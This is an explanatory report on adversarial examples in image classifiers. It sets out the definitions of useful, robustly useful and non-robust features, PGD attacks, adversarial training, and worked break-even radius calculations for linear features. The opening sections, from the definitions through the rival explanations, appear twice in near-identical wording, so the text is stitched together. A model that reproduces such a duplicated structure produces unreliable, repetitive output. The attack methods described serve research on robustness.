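# Useful and robustly useful features: how correlation with the label is defined under bounded perturbation, and what the definitions capture

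## The definitions and the problem they were meant to solve

An image classifier takes the pixel values of a picture and returns a class, such as "dog" or "truck". Engineers usually build one by adjusting a neural network's parameters until its answers match the labels on a set of training pictures. The trained classifier can label new pictures very accurately and still fail when someone alters a picture by an amount too small for a person to notice. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) traces such failures to patterns in the data that predict the class but that a tiny alteration can reverse. To make this claim exact, the paper measures each pattern's average agreement with the correct label twice, first on ordinary inputs and then after the worst alteration within fixed limits.

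The definitions assume classification with two classes. An input x is a list of numbers (for a picture, the pixel values). Its label y is +1 for one class and −1 for the other. Pairs (x, y) come from a data distribution D, and E[…] is the average over these pairs. A classifier C maps each input to +1 or −1, and its standard accuracy is the share of new pairs from D for which C(x) equals y.

### Small changes that flip the answer

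Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, introduced the term "adversarial example" for an image with a hardly perceptible change that makes a network misclassify it. They used numerical optimisation to search for the smallest change that would produce a chosen wrong answer, and found one for every image they tried, on every network they studied. Changes of about 0.0065 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, were enough to make the photograph classifier AlexNet label randomly chosen pictures "ostrich".

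Random changes of that size do very little. Szegedy and colleagues added noise of standard deviation 1 to handwritten digits, and the classifier still got about half of them right, though a person could hardly read them. Changes of about 0.06, computed to cause errors, brought its accuracy to zero. So the direction of the change matters far more than its size. Many of the altered images also caused errors in other networks, including ones with a different number of layers and ones trained on separate data. Researchers call this transfer.

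Studying the problem exactly requires specifying which changes to an input count. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) defines a set of allowed perturbations around each input. The procedure that picks a change from this set is conventionally called the adversary. The set is usually a norm ball, which contains every change δ (delta) whose size ‖δ‖ is at most ε (epsilon), the perturbation radius. The ℓ∞ norm measures size by the largest change to any one pixel value, and the ℓ2 norm by the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Ilyas and colleagues used an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. Each image consists of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1, so a change of that size, spread evenly, moves each number by about 0.009, or a little over two of the 255 steps in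 an ordinary image file. The ball only roughly approximates the set of changes that leave an image looking the same to a person, and Mądry and colleagues left fuller notions of perceptual similarity to future work.

A classifier's robust accuracy is the share of inputs that it classifies correctly under every allowed perturbation. Nobody can try them all, so researchers search for a harmful one, usually with projected gradient descent (PGD). PGD starts at the original image or at a random point in the allowed ball around it. It computes how the classifier's loss (the penalty for a wrong or unsure answer) would respond to a small change in each pixel, then takes a short step in the direction that raises the loss. If the step leaves the ball, PGD returns to the nearest point inside before repeating the process. An attacker who wants a particular wrong class instead takes steps that lower the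 loss for that class. PGD may miss the worst perturbation, so the robust accuracy it measures is an upper bound on the true one. Mądry and colleagues restarted the search 100,000 times around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered closely, which gives some reassurance that PGD does not miss much worse perturbations.

Adversarial training puts this search inside the training loop. Ordinary training chooses parameters θ (theta) that make the average loss small; adversarial training chooses them to make the average worst-case loss small:

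min over θ of E[ max_{δ∈Δ(x)} L(θ, x+δ, y) ]

Here Δ(x) is the set of perturbations allowed at x, and L is the loss. In practice, PGD perturbs each training image, and the network then takes an ordinary training step on the perturbed image. Ilyas and colleagues used seven PGD steps, each a fifth of the radius. Their ordinary CIFAR-10 network had a standard accuracy of 95.25% and a robust accuracy of 0.0% at radius 0.5. With adversarial training, the figures were 90.83% and 70.90%.

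### Fault of the model or pattern in the data

Before 2019 most researchers treated adversarial examples as a defect of the classifier. Szegedy and colleagues described them as "blind spots" and as improbable pockets in the space of images that random sampling would hardly ever hit. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, compared trained classifiers to a Potemkin village, a façade that holds up on natural data but not elsewhere. They attributed adversarial examples to linearity. If a classifier adds up n inputs with weights of average size m, an adversary who moves every input by ε in the unfavourable direction shifts the total by ε·m·n, which can be large even when ε is small, provided n is large enough. A linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s with 1.6% error had 99% error after such a change with ε at 0.25. This calculation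 explains the size of the effect but not whether the weights follow something real in the data or an accident of training, which became the point in dispute.

In *Discussion and Author Responses*, a reply to their critics, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) distinguish two possible worlds. In World 1, a classifier gives a large weight to some quantity that doesn't help on new natural images, and the adversary exploits it. Better training, such as training with less overfitting, would then remove the vulnerability. In World 2, the quantity does help on new images. Ordinary training rewards the classifier for relying on it, so repairing defects in the model will not remove the vulnerability.

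Ilyas and colleagues' main evidence for World 2 came from relabelled images. They perturbed each training image so that a network would mistake it for another class, labelled it with that class, and trained a new network on the results. Nearly every label looked wrong to a person, yet the new network did well on unmodified test images with their correct labels. In World 1 it should have failed, because the perturbations would have added only meaningless quantities to the images.

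Ilyas and colleagues also answered the rival explanations of the time, with varying success. Some theorists had argued from geometry that in very high-dimensional spaces, for certain data distributions, any decision boundary must pass close to a large share of the inputs. Ilyas and colleagues replied that adversarial training does produce reasonably robust classifiers on standard datasets. This refutes the claim that robustness is impossible, but 70.90% is well short of 90.83%, and a geometric barrier could still explain part of the gap. The relabelled images seem to me a stronger reply to the view that adversarial examples come from overfitting, because what the new network learned from them also worked on fresh data. Others had proposed that robust classification needs more training data than ordinary classification. Ilyas and colleagues accepted this and saw it as a consequence of their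 own view, since a network that must ignore some predictive patterns has less to learn from.

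## The definitions and the problem they were meant to solve

An image classifier takes the pixel values of a picture and returns a class, such as "dog" or "truck". Engineers usually build one by training a neural network on labelled pictures, adjusting its parameters until its answers match the labels. The trained network can label new pictures very accurately and still fail when someone alters a picture too slightly for a person to notice. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, traced such failures to patterns in the data that predict the class but that a tiny alteration can reverse. They made this claim precise by defining two numbers for each pattern: its average agreement with the correct label on ordinary inputs, and its average agreement after the worst alteration within fixed limits.

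The definitions use classification with two classes. An input x is a list of numbers, such as the pixel values of a picture. Its label y is +1 for one class and −1 for the other. Pairs (x, y) come from a data distribution D, and E[…] stands for the average over pairs drawn from D. A classifier C maps each input to +1 or −1, and its standard accuracy is the share of new pairs drawn from D for which C(x) equals y.

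### Small changes that flip the answer

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the term "adversarial example" for an image with a barely perceptible change that makes a network misclassify it. They used numerical optimisation to search for the smallest change that would produce a chosen wrong answer, and they found a suitable one for every image they tried, on every network they studied. Changes of about 0.0065 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, made the photograph classifier AlexNet label a set of randomly chosen pictures "ostrich".

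Random changes of that size do very little. When Szegedy and colleagues added noise of standard deviation 1 to handwritten digits, a person could hardly read them, yet the classifier still got about half of them right. Changes of about 0.06, computed to fool the classifier, brought its accuracy to zero. So the direction of the change matters far more than its size. Many of the altered images also fooled other networks, including some with a different number of layers and some trained on separate data, which researchers call transfer.

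Studying the problem exactly requires specifying which changes to an input are allowed. The procedure that picks the change is conventionally called the adversary. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) gave the adversary a set of allowed perturbations around each input. This set is usually a norm ball, which contains every change δ (delta) whose size ‖δ‖ is at most ε (epsilon), the perturbation radius. The ℓ∞ norm measures size by the largest change to any one pixel value, and the ℓ2 norm by the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

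Ilyas and colleagues used an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. Each image consists of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1, so a change of that size, spread evenly, moves each number by about 0.009, or a little over two of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file. The ball only roughly captures which images look the same to a person, and Mądry and colleagues left fuller notions of perceptual similarity to future work.

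A classifier's robust accuracy is the share of inputs that it classifies correctly under every allowed perturbation. Nobody can try every perturbation, so researchers search for a bad one, usually with projected gradient descent (PGD). PGD starts at the original image or at a random point in the ball of allowed perturbations around it. It computes how the classifier's loss (the penalty for a wrong or unsure answer) would respond to a small change in each pixel, takes a short step in a direction that raises the loss, and, if the step has left the ball, returns to the nearest point inside. Then it repeats. An attacker who wants a particular wrong class instead takes steps that lower the loss for that class. PGD may miss the worst perturbation, so the robust accuracy it measures is an upper bound on the true one. Mądry and colleagues restarted the search 100,000 times around each of several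 images and found that the final losses clustered closely, which gives some reassurance about this limitation.

Adversarial training puts this search inside the training loop. Ordinary training chooses parameters θ (theta) that make the average loss small. Adversarial training chooses them to make the average worst-case loss small:

min over θ of E[ max_{δ∈Δ(x)} L(θ, x+δ, y) ]

Here Δ(x) is the set of perturbations allowed at x, and L is the loss. In practice, adversarial training uses PGD to attack each training image, then takes an ordinary training step on the attacked image. The ordinary CIFAR-10 network of Ilyas and colleagues had a standard accuracy of 95.25% and a robust accuracy of 0.0% at radius 0.5. With adversarial training, standard accuracy fell to 90.83% and robust accuracy rose to 70.90%.

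### Fault of the model or pattern in the data

Much of the work before 2019 treated adversarial examples as a defect of the classifier. Szegedy and colleagues wrote of "blind spots" and of improbable pockets in the space of images that random sampling would hardly ever hit. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, compared trained classifiers to a Potemkin village, convincing on natural data but exposed as a fake elsewhere. They attributed the problem to linearity. If a classifier adds up n inputs with weights of average size m, an adversary who moves every input by ε in the unfavourable direction shifts the total by ε·m·n, which can be large even for a small ε if n is large enough. One linear classifier had 1.6% error at telling handwritten 3s from 7s, and such a change with ε at 0.25 raised its error to 99%. The calculation explains the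 size of the effect but not whether the weights reflect a real pattern in the data or an accident of training, which became the point in dispute.

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues describe two possible worlds in *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019), their reply to comments on the 2019 paper. In World 1, a classifier gives a large weight to some quantity that does not help on new natural images, and the adversary exploits it. Better training, for instance with less overfitting, might then remove the vulnerability. In World 2, the quantity does help on new images. Ordinary training rewards a classifier for relying on it, so repairing defects in the model will not remove the vulnerability.

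The main evidence for World 2 came from relabelled images. Ilyas and colleagues attacked training images so that a network would misclassify each as some other class, labelled each image with that other class, and trained a new network on the result. The labels looked wrong to a person, but the new network did well on unaltered test images with their correct labels. In World 1 it should have failed, because the attack would have added only meaningless quantities to the images.

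Ilyas and colleagues also responded to rival explanations of adversarial examples, with varying success. Several theorists had argued from geometry that in very high-dimensional spaces, for certain data distributions, any decision boundary must pass close to a large share of the inputs. Ilyas and colleagues replied that adversarial training does produce reasonably robust classifiers on standard datasets. That refutes the claim that robustness is impossible, but the adversarially trained network's accuracy was 70.90% on perturbed images and 90.83% on unperturbed ones, and a geometric barrier could still account for part of the gap. They had a stronger reply to the view that adversarial examples come from overfitting, because what the new network learned from the relabelled images held on fresh data. Another theory held that robust classification needs more training data than ordinary classification.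 Ilyas and colleagues considered this consistent with their own account, because a network that must ignore some of the predictive patterns has less to learn from and so should need more examples.

None of this excludes World 1. *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) argues that both worlds exist at once, and Engstrom and colleagues agreed that they had never meant to rule out World 1 adversarial examples. *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) records several successful replications of the experiments, two of them by researchers who were initially sceptical, and no failed ones.

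Researchers still disagree about what causes adversarial examples. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, describe the 2019 theory as widely accepted but incomplete, for much the reason Nakkiran gave. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) proposes instead that the main cause is interference between features that share directions inside a network.

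### The three definitions

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function f that maps an input to a real number. It could measure how furry the animal in a picture is, or return the value of one pixel, the activation of a unit deep in a network, or the result of a formula that would mean nothing to anyone. They shift and scale each feature to have mean zero and variance one over the data, so E[f(x)] = 0 and E[f(x)²] = 1. Without this step, doubling a feature would double its usefulness score.

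A feature is ρ-useful (ρ is "rho", a number above zero) if

E[ y·f(x) ] ≥ ρ

A feature f is ρ-useful if the product of the label and the feature's value, averaged over the data, is at least ρ. The product is positive when the feature and the label have the same sign and negative when they have opposite signs. The feature's usefulness is the largest ρ for which the inequality holds. If the average is negative, −f is useful.

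A feature's usefulness, E[y·f(x)], cannot exceed 1, because the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality bounds it by √(E[y²]·E[f(x)²]) and both averages equal 1. A feature reaches this maximum only if it equals the label on every input, which requires classes of equal size because f must have mean zero. If nine inputs in ten belong to one class, the label averages 0.8 and the maximum drops to √(1 − 0.8²) = 0.6.

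A useful feature is γ-robustly useful (γ is "gamma", again above zero) if

E[ inf_{δ∈Δ(x)} y·f(x+δ) ] ≥ γ

The symbol "inf", for infimum, means the greatest lower bound, which is the minimum whenever a minimum exists. Here it is the lowest value to which the product of label and feature can fall, for a given input and its label, under any allowed perturbation delta. The definition requires the average of these lowest values over the data to be at least gamma. Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, uses a norm ball of radius ε as the allowed set and calls this average the feature's robust usefulness. Written as γ(ε), it equals ρ at radius zero and never rises as ε grows, because a larger ball contains every perturbation in a smaller one.

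The infimum is inside the average because the adversary sees each input and its label before choosing a perturbation. It can lower the feature's value on an input labelled +1 and raise it on an input labelled −1. If the infimum were outside, the adversary would have to add the same perturbation to every input, which is a much weaker attack.

The formula keeps the label y fixed while the input changes, on the assumption that no change within the ball alters the true class. The scaling of f is also fixed and holds only for the unperturbed data, so robust usefulness can fall far below −1. The formula also uses the values of f at perturbed inputs, where there may be no natural data. Nakkiran objects on this basis that the resulting notion of a non-robust feature is vacuous, and Ilyas and colleagues concede that their definitions do not exactly match the intuitive notion.

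The remaining definition covers the features that the dispute was about. A useful non-robust feature has a usefulness "bounded away from zero" but is not γ-robustly useful for any γ ≥ 0, so its robust usefulness is negative. For a single feature, "bounded away from zero" has no exact meaning without a specified threshold.

A feature whose robust usefulness is exactly zero falls in neither class. It is not robust, because robustness requires γ > 0, and it is not non-robust, because it satisfies the inequality with γ = 0. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) closes this gap by counting every useful feature that is not robust as non-robust. The gap matters little in practice, but the radius at which a feature's robust usefulness reaches zero is informative, and "break-even radius" is a convenient name for it.

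A useful feature is thus non-robust only if an attack can make its correlation with the label negative. A feature whose correlation falls from 0.9 to 0.05 still counts as robust, even though it has lost nearly all its predictive value. One that falls from 0.1 to −0.01 is non-robust, because on average it now indicates the wrong class. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) applies the same idea to problems with many classes, where a feature is nonrobust if a perturbation makes it correlate with a different class. Whether a feature counts as robust also depends on the norm and radius used to bound the perturbation.

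### What training rewards

Ilyas and colleagues model a classifier as a weighted vote of features:

C(x) = sign( b + Σ w_f·f(x) )

Each feature f has a weight w_f, the sum runs over the features in use, and b is a constant called the bias. The sign of the total is the predicted label. This description fits a neural network quite well, because the last layer computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's activations, which can serve as the features.

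The paper uses a simple training loss, the negative average of the label times the classifier's total, which is a bias plus the weighted sum of the features. If the classes are of equal size, the bias averages out and the loss becomes −Σ w_f·ρ_f, where ρ_f is the usefulness of feature f. Usefulness is the only property of a feature that affects this loss, and a positive weight on any useful feature lowers it. This somewhat exaggerates the incentive to use every useful feature. The loss has no minimum unless something limits the weights, and it ignores overlap between features, whereas under a more realistic loss a useful feature that duplicates another may get little weight. But more realistic losses do not include robust usefulness either, so nothing in ordinary training losses favors a robust feature over an equally useful non-robust one.

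Adversarial training changes how a feature's weight affects the loss. Take a classifier with a single feature whose usefulness ρ is positive and whose robust usefulness γ(ε) is negative. With a positive weight w, the worst-case loss is −w·γ(ε), which is above zero. With a negative weight, the loss is above zero even before the attack. The best weight is therefore zero, and the classifier drops a feature that ordinary training would have used. For a robust feature, a positive weight still lowers the loss, but by γ(ε) per unit of weight instead of ρ.

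With several features, the sum is harder to separate into a term for each feature, because the adversary must choose one perturbation that affects them all. Ilyas and colleagues therefore say that adversarial training keeps the classifier from learning a useful but non-robust *combination* of features. They loosely adapted the framework from Tsipras and colleagues, who had studied data with one strongly predictive input and many weak ones.

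### Four inputs worked by hand

Suppose each input x is a single number and the data consist of four equally likely inputs, 0.95 and 0.55 with label +1, and 0.45 and 0.20 with label −1. A feature equals −1.4 for x < 0.25, −0.2 for 0.25 ≤ x < 0.5, 0.2 for 0.5 ≤ x < 0.75, and 1.4 for x ≥ 0.75. Its values on the four inputs are 1.4, 0.2, −0.2 and −1.4. Their mean is zero and their mean square is (1.96 + 0.04 + 0.04 + 1.96)/4 = 1, so the feature is already on the required scale.

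Each label has the same sign as the feature's value, so the usefulness is ρ = (1.4 + 0.2 + 0.2 + 1.4)/4 = 0.8. To find γ(ε), we move each input with label +1 down by ε and each input with label −1 up by ε, which is the worst the adversary can do because this feature never decreases as x grows.

| Input x | Label y | y·f(x), no attack | Lowest value, ε = 0.10 | Lowest value, ε = 0.25 | Lowest value, ε = 0.35 |
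|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | +1 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 0.55 | +1 | 0.2 | −0.2 | −0.2 | −1.4 |
| 0.45 | −1 | 0.2 | −0.2 | −0.2 | −1.4 |
| 0.20 | −1 | 1.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | −0.2 |
| **Average** | | **0.8** | **0.3** | **0** | **−0.7** |

At radius 0.10 the adversary already reverses the feature's sign on two of the four inputs, but the feature counts as robust because the definition depends only on the average, which is 0.3. Just beyond the break-even radius of 0.20, the input at 0.95 drops out of the top step and the average falls to zero. At 0.25 the average is still exactly zero, so the feature is neither robust nor non-robust. At 0.35 the feature is non-robust, with γ = −0.7, although it still has the correct sign on one input.

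In this example, it matters whether the infimum is taken separately for each input or once for all of them. Suppose the adversary at radius 0.35 had to move all four inputs by the same amount. Its best choice would be to move them up by 0.35, giving products of 1.4, 1.4, −1.4 and −0.2 and an average of 0.3. Because this shift raises the product for the input at 0.55 while lowering it for the one at 0.45, the feature would count as robust at a radius where its robust usefulness is −0.7.

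## A linear feature, worked out at every perturbation radius

The four-input feature has a robust usefulness of 0.3 at radius 0.10 and −0.7 at radius 0.35, so describing how well it withstands attack takes the whole curve γ(ε), which starts at ρ and never rises. *Adversarial Robustness Curves* (Göpfert, Göpfert and Hammer, 2019) proposes the same approach for whole classifiers. It plots the share of inputs that an adversary can get misclassified as a function of the radius, instead of reporting it at a single radius. For most features nobody can compute the curve exactly, but a linear feature's curve is a straight line, and simple algebra gives the radius at which it reaches zero.

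### How fast the curve can fall

A feature f is L-Lipschitz if a change δ in the input never changes f by more than L·‖δ‖. An adversary with radius ε can then lower y·f(x) by at most Lε on any input. Averaging over the data gives

γ(ε) ≥ ρ − Lε

so the feature is robust at every radius below ρ/L. Some researchers use the same reasoning to guarantee the robustness of classifiers. Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, train networks in which every layer is 1-Lipschitz in the ℓ2 norm, which makes the whole network 1-Lipschitz. If the correct class then leads every other class by more than √2·ε in the network's scores, no perturbation of size ε can change the answer. The factor √2 allows for an attack that lowers one score while raising another. Checking the condition takes one run of the network and no search for attacks.

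The constant L must describe the feature after scaling to variance one. A function that hardly varies over the data needs a large multiplier to reach that variance, and the multiplier raises L by the same factor.

The Lipschitz bound can be very pessimistic, because L reflects the steepest slope anywhere. For small radii the average slope at the data gives a better estimate. If f is differentiable,

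γ(ε) ≈ ρ − ε·E[ ‖∇f(x)‖_* ]

The gradient ∇f(x) lists how fast f changes with each input number. Its dual norm, ‖∇f(x)‖_*, is the largest change in f that a perturbation of size 1 would cause if the slope stayed constant. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2018) derives the corresponding estimate for a network's loss, and taking −y·f(x) as the loss gives the formula above. The estimate becomes exact only as ε shrinks to zero. At larger radii the curvature of f could matter more than its slope, although the paper's experiments suggest that the slope accounts for most of the damage in practical networks.

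The estimate can fail badly, as it does for the four-input feature. The feature's steps are flat, so the gradient is zero at all four inputs and the estimate stays at 0.8 at every radius. The true curve is 0.8 below radius 0.05 but 0.3 just past it. The Lipschitz bound doesn't apply either, since a function that jumps has no finite L.

### The formula for a linear feature

Goh restricted the question to features of the form

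f(x) = aᵀx / ‖a‖_Σ

Here a is a list of weights, one for each input number, and aᵀx is the weighted sum of the inputs. The data have mean zero, and Σ = E[xxᵀ] is their covariance matrix. The denominator ‖a‖_Σ = √(aᵀΣa) is the standard deviation of the weighted sum over the data, so dividing by it gives the feature a variance of one.

A perturbation changes a linear feature by the same amount whatever the input was:

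y·f(x+δ) = y·f(x) + y·aᵀδ / ‖a‖_Σ

The adversary therefore only has to make y·aᵀδ as low as possible. A norm ball that contains δ also contains −δ, so the lowest value is the same for both labels. It is −ε‖a‖_*, where the dual norm of a is the largest value of aᵀδ over all perturbations of size at most 1. Averaging over the data gives Goh's formula:

γ(ε) = ρ − ε·‖a‖_* / ‖a‖_Σ

The dual norm depends on the adversary's norm. Under the ℓ2 norm, the most damaging perturbation points along a or directly against it, and the dual norm is again the ℓ2 norm. Under the ℓ∞ norm, the adversary can move every input number by the full ε in whichever direction does harm, given the sign of its weight, so the dual norm is the sum of the absolute weights. For weights of 3 and −4, the dual norm is 5 against an ℓ2 adversary and 7 against an ℓ∞ adversary. The shift of ε·m·n that Goodfellow and colleagues calculated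 for n weights of average size m is ε times the sum of the absolute weights.

The slope is thus a ratio of two sizes of a, one set by the adversary's norm and the other by how much the data vary along a. Ilyas and colleagues found a similar relation for data from two Gaussian (bell-shaped) classes. They attributed the vulnerability of the ordinary maximum-likelihood classifier to a mismatch between the distances natural to the data and the ℓ2 distance that limits the adversary. For a fixed total variance, the classifier was least vulnerable when the data varied equally in every direction.

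Göpfert and colleagues proved that, for any linear classifier, changing the norm only stretches or compresses the robustness curve along the radius axis. The same holds for the line of a linear feature, because the norm enters Goh's formula only through ‖a‖_*. But the amount of stretching depends on the feature. Replacing an ℓ2 adversary with an ℓ∞ adversary of the same radius doesn't change the line for a feature that depends on a single number of a CIFAR-10 image, but it makes the line about 55 times as steep (√3,072 ≈ 55) for a feature that gives all 3,072 numbers equal weight. Changing the norm can therefore change which of two features is more robust.

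### The break-even radius

Goh's note gives the formula for γ(ε) but goes no further. This report derives the break-even radius of a linear feature and the upper bound on that radius.

The usefulness of a linear feature is ρ = aᵀE[yx]/‖a‖_Σ, where E[yx] is the average of each input multiplied by its label. Setting γ(ε) to zero and solving for ε gives the break-even radius:

ε₀ = aᵀE[yx] / ‖a‖_*

The term ‖a‖_Σ cancels. Extra noise in the data lowers the feature's usefulness but flattens the line in the same proportion, so the line still reaches zero at the same radius.

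The definition of the dual norm implies that aᵀv ≤ ‖a‖_*·‖v‖ for any vector v. With v = E[yx], this becomes

ε₀ ≤ ‖E[yx]‖

If the classes are of equal size and their means are μ₊ and μ₋, then E[yx] = (μ₊ − μ₋)/2, so no linear feature has a break-even radius greater than half the distance between the class means, measured in the adversary's norm. Against an ℓ2 adversary, weights proportional to μ₊ − μ₋ reach this limit. Unequal class sizes lower the limit. If a share p of the inputs has label +1, the factor of one half becomes 2p(1 − p), which is 0.18 when 90% of the inputs belong to one class.

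The limit is half the distance between the class means because the adversary can then shift every input in each class by that distance towards the other class, which makes the two means coincide. Every weighted sum then has the same average in both classes.

If both classes are Gaussian with the same covariance, this shift makes the two distributions identical, so nonlinear classifiers do no better than linear ones. For Gaussians with identity covariance, *Adversarial Risk via Optimal Transport and Optimal Couplings* (2019) proves that at this radius and above, the lowest possible robust error is one half, which a constant classifier achieves. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* (2019) proves that linear classifiers are optimal against a bounded adversary for any shared covariance, when the two means are negatives of each other.

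On other data, nonlinear features can exceed the limit. Suppose the two labels are equally common, inputs with label +1 lie at −2 or 2 with equal probability, and inputs with label −1 lie at 0. Both class means are 0, so every linear feature is useless. The feature |x| − 1 equals the label on every input, and its break-even radius is 1.

### Two inputs that change places

Suppose the two labels are equally common and each example consists of two numbers. Input 1 is y plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1. Input 2 is 0.1y plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.01. Each feature is one of these inputs, scaled to variance one. A weight vector whose only nonzero entry is 1 has dual norm 1 for both ℓ2 and ℓ∞ adversaries, so the calculation is the same for either.

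Input 1 has variance 1 + 1 = 2 and standard deviation √2, so its usefulness is 1/√2 ≈ 0.707 and its line has a slope of −0.707. Input 2 has variance 0.01 + 0.0001 = 0.0101 and standard deviation of about 0.1005. Its usefulness is 0.1/0.1005 ≈ 0.995, but its line has a slope of −9.95.

| Radius ε | γ(ε), input 1 | γ(ε), input 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.707 | 0.995 |
| 0.01 | 0.700 | 0.896 |
| 0.03 | 0.686 | 0.697 |
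| 0.05 | 0.672 | 0.498 |
| 0.10 | 0.636 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 0.354 | −3.98 |
| 1.00 | 0 | −8.96 |

The lines cross at about ε = 0.031. Input 2 has the higher robust usefulness below that radius, and input 1 has the higher above it. Both are robust features at radius 0.05. At radius 0.5, input 1 is still robust, but input 2 is a useful non-robust feature. At radius 2, both are non-robust. Whether either input is a robust feature therefore depends on the radius.

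Shrinking input 2 further would not change its usefulness. Prach and Lampert use an extreme case of this in a theoretical construction, where one input has the same sign as the label on every example but a tiny magnitude s. Its usefulness is 1, the highest possible, and its break-even radius is s, which can be arbitrarily small.

Robust usefulness and robust accuracy can also rank features differently. At radius 0.05, input 2 has lower robust usefulness than input 1 (0.498 against 0.672). But a classifier that uses only the sign of input 2 still classifies almost every example correctly after the attack, because the remaining signal of 0.05 is five times the noise. Using only the sign of input 1 gives about 83% accuracy. Input 1 overtakes input 2 in robust accuracy only at about ε = 0.091. Tsilivis and Kempe (2022), in *What Can the Neural Tangent Kernel Tell Us About Adversarial Robustness?*,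 define usefulness and robustness by a feature's accuracy as a classifier instead of its correlation with the label, partly because accuracy extends easily to more than two classes.

The ranking of trained classifiers can also change with the perturbation radius. In *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020) compared four CIFAR-10 networks trained in different ways to resist attack. The adversarially trained network had the lowest robust error at an ℓ∞ radius of 1/255, 38%, but the highest at 8/255, 92%. A network trained with a different robust loss had an error of 43% at the smaller radius and 73% at the larger. Unlike two straight lines, the curves of nonlinear classifiers can cross more than once. Risse and colleagues proved that for any two disjoint sets of radii, there are a data distribution and two classifiers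 such that one classifier is better at every radius in the first set and the other is better at every radius in the second.

Reporting a single radius was nevertheless common. Of 22 papers on adversarial robustness that Risse and colleagues checked from three machine learning conferences, 12 gave results for only one radius. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) found that 17 CIFAR-10 defences moved by at least five places in the ranking when the ℓ2 radius varied. It proposes ranking defences by the whole curve of results across radii.

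### Trucks, frogs and singular vectors

Goh used the formula to look for useful non-robust features in real images, with the trucks and frogs in CIFAR-10 as the two classes. The candidates were the singular vectors of the data, which are perpendicular directions in pixel space, ordered by how much the images vary along them. Each vector gives a linear feature whose weights can be viewed as an image.

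Goh's plot has the logarithm of a feature's usefulness on one axis and the logarithm of ‖a‖_Σ/‖a‖, which Goh calls the feature's log robustness, on the other. Against an ℓ2 adversary, this ratio is the inverse of the line's steepness. For a singular vector, the ratio equals the singular value λ, the spread of the images along that direction, so γ(ε) = ρ − ε/λ and the break-even radius is ρλ. A useful non-robust feature would have high usefulness and a small λ.

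Goh found that high-frequency directions, whose patterns alternate rapidly from pixel to pixel, were both less useful and less robust than the others. Useful non-robust features were, in Goh's words, "conspicuously absent" from the plot. Goh still built two of them by combining directions. One adds up many weak features, and the other mixes a robust feature with a useless one.

Both of Goh's constructions are linear, so the plot cannot rule out linear features of this kind in the data. It covers one pair of classes and one set of directions, the singular vectors, which depend only on how the pixels vary, not on the labels. A direction that separates the classes well may not be one of them.

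Later work on CIFAR-10 confirms that low-variance directions carry plenty of information when a classifier uses many of them at once. Prach and Lampert projected the images onto subspaces containing only a tiny part of their total variance. Classifiers trained on these projections still reached high standard accuracy, although the same subspaces are useless for robust classification. This is compatible with Goh's plot, since each direction in such a subspace may be weak on its own.

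Some single nonlinear features are useful and non-robust. Tsilivis and Kempe found examples using the neural tangent kernel, a function that describes how a very wide network learns under small training steps. The kernel splits the network's predictions into nonlinear features, each with an eigenvalue that governs how early the network learns it. For the task of telling cars from planes, they plotted these features by usefulness and robustness, much as Goh had done. The features with the largest eigenvalues tended to be robust, which resembles Goh's result for directions with large singular values, but some of the others were useful and non-robust. The gap in Goh's plot therefore seems specific to the singular vectors of pixel data.

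### Why a strong signal counts as a robust feature

Goh's formula explains the assumption in some theoretical work that features with a strong signal are robust and features with a weak signal are not. *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness* (Li and Li, 2024) models an image as a set of patches. A few patches contain a strong signal of the class, such as a cat's ears, and many contain a weak signal about as large as the background noise. Li and Li call the strong signals robust features and the weak ones non-robust, and choose a perturbation radius on the scale of the noise.

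Multiplying an input by a constant c does not change its usefulness, because the feature is rescaled to variance one, but it multiplies the break-even radius by c. Among equally useful inputs, the one with the larger amplitude is therefore robust at larger radii. At a radius between the break-even radii of two such inputs, only the feature from the larger-amplitude input is robust.

Elimadi (2026, *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*) based a small experiment on this criterion. A toy network compresses 100 input numbers into 20 and is trained to reconstruct all 100. Elimadi multiplied 30 inputs by 6.0 and the other 70 by 0.2, labelling the first group robust and the second non-robust. By the formula, a robust input would have a break-even radius 30 times that of an equally useful non-robust one. Elimadi trained networks at four levels of sparsity, the average share of inputs that are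 zero. With adversarial training, the network dropped exactly the 70 non-robust inputs at every level. With ordinary training, it dropped none at the two highest levels.

The attack radius was a tenth of the average ℓ2 norm of an input vector. At the highest sparsity, where about one number in ten was active, this was roughly 0.9. Active faint inputs had values just below 0.2, and active strong ones had values between 5.4 and 6. The attack could erase or reverse any faint input but change a strong one by only about a sixth, so the division into robust and non-robust inputs was built into the data.

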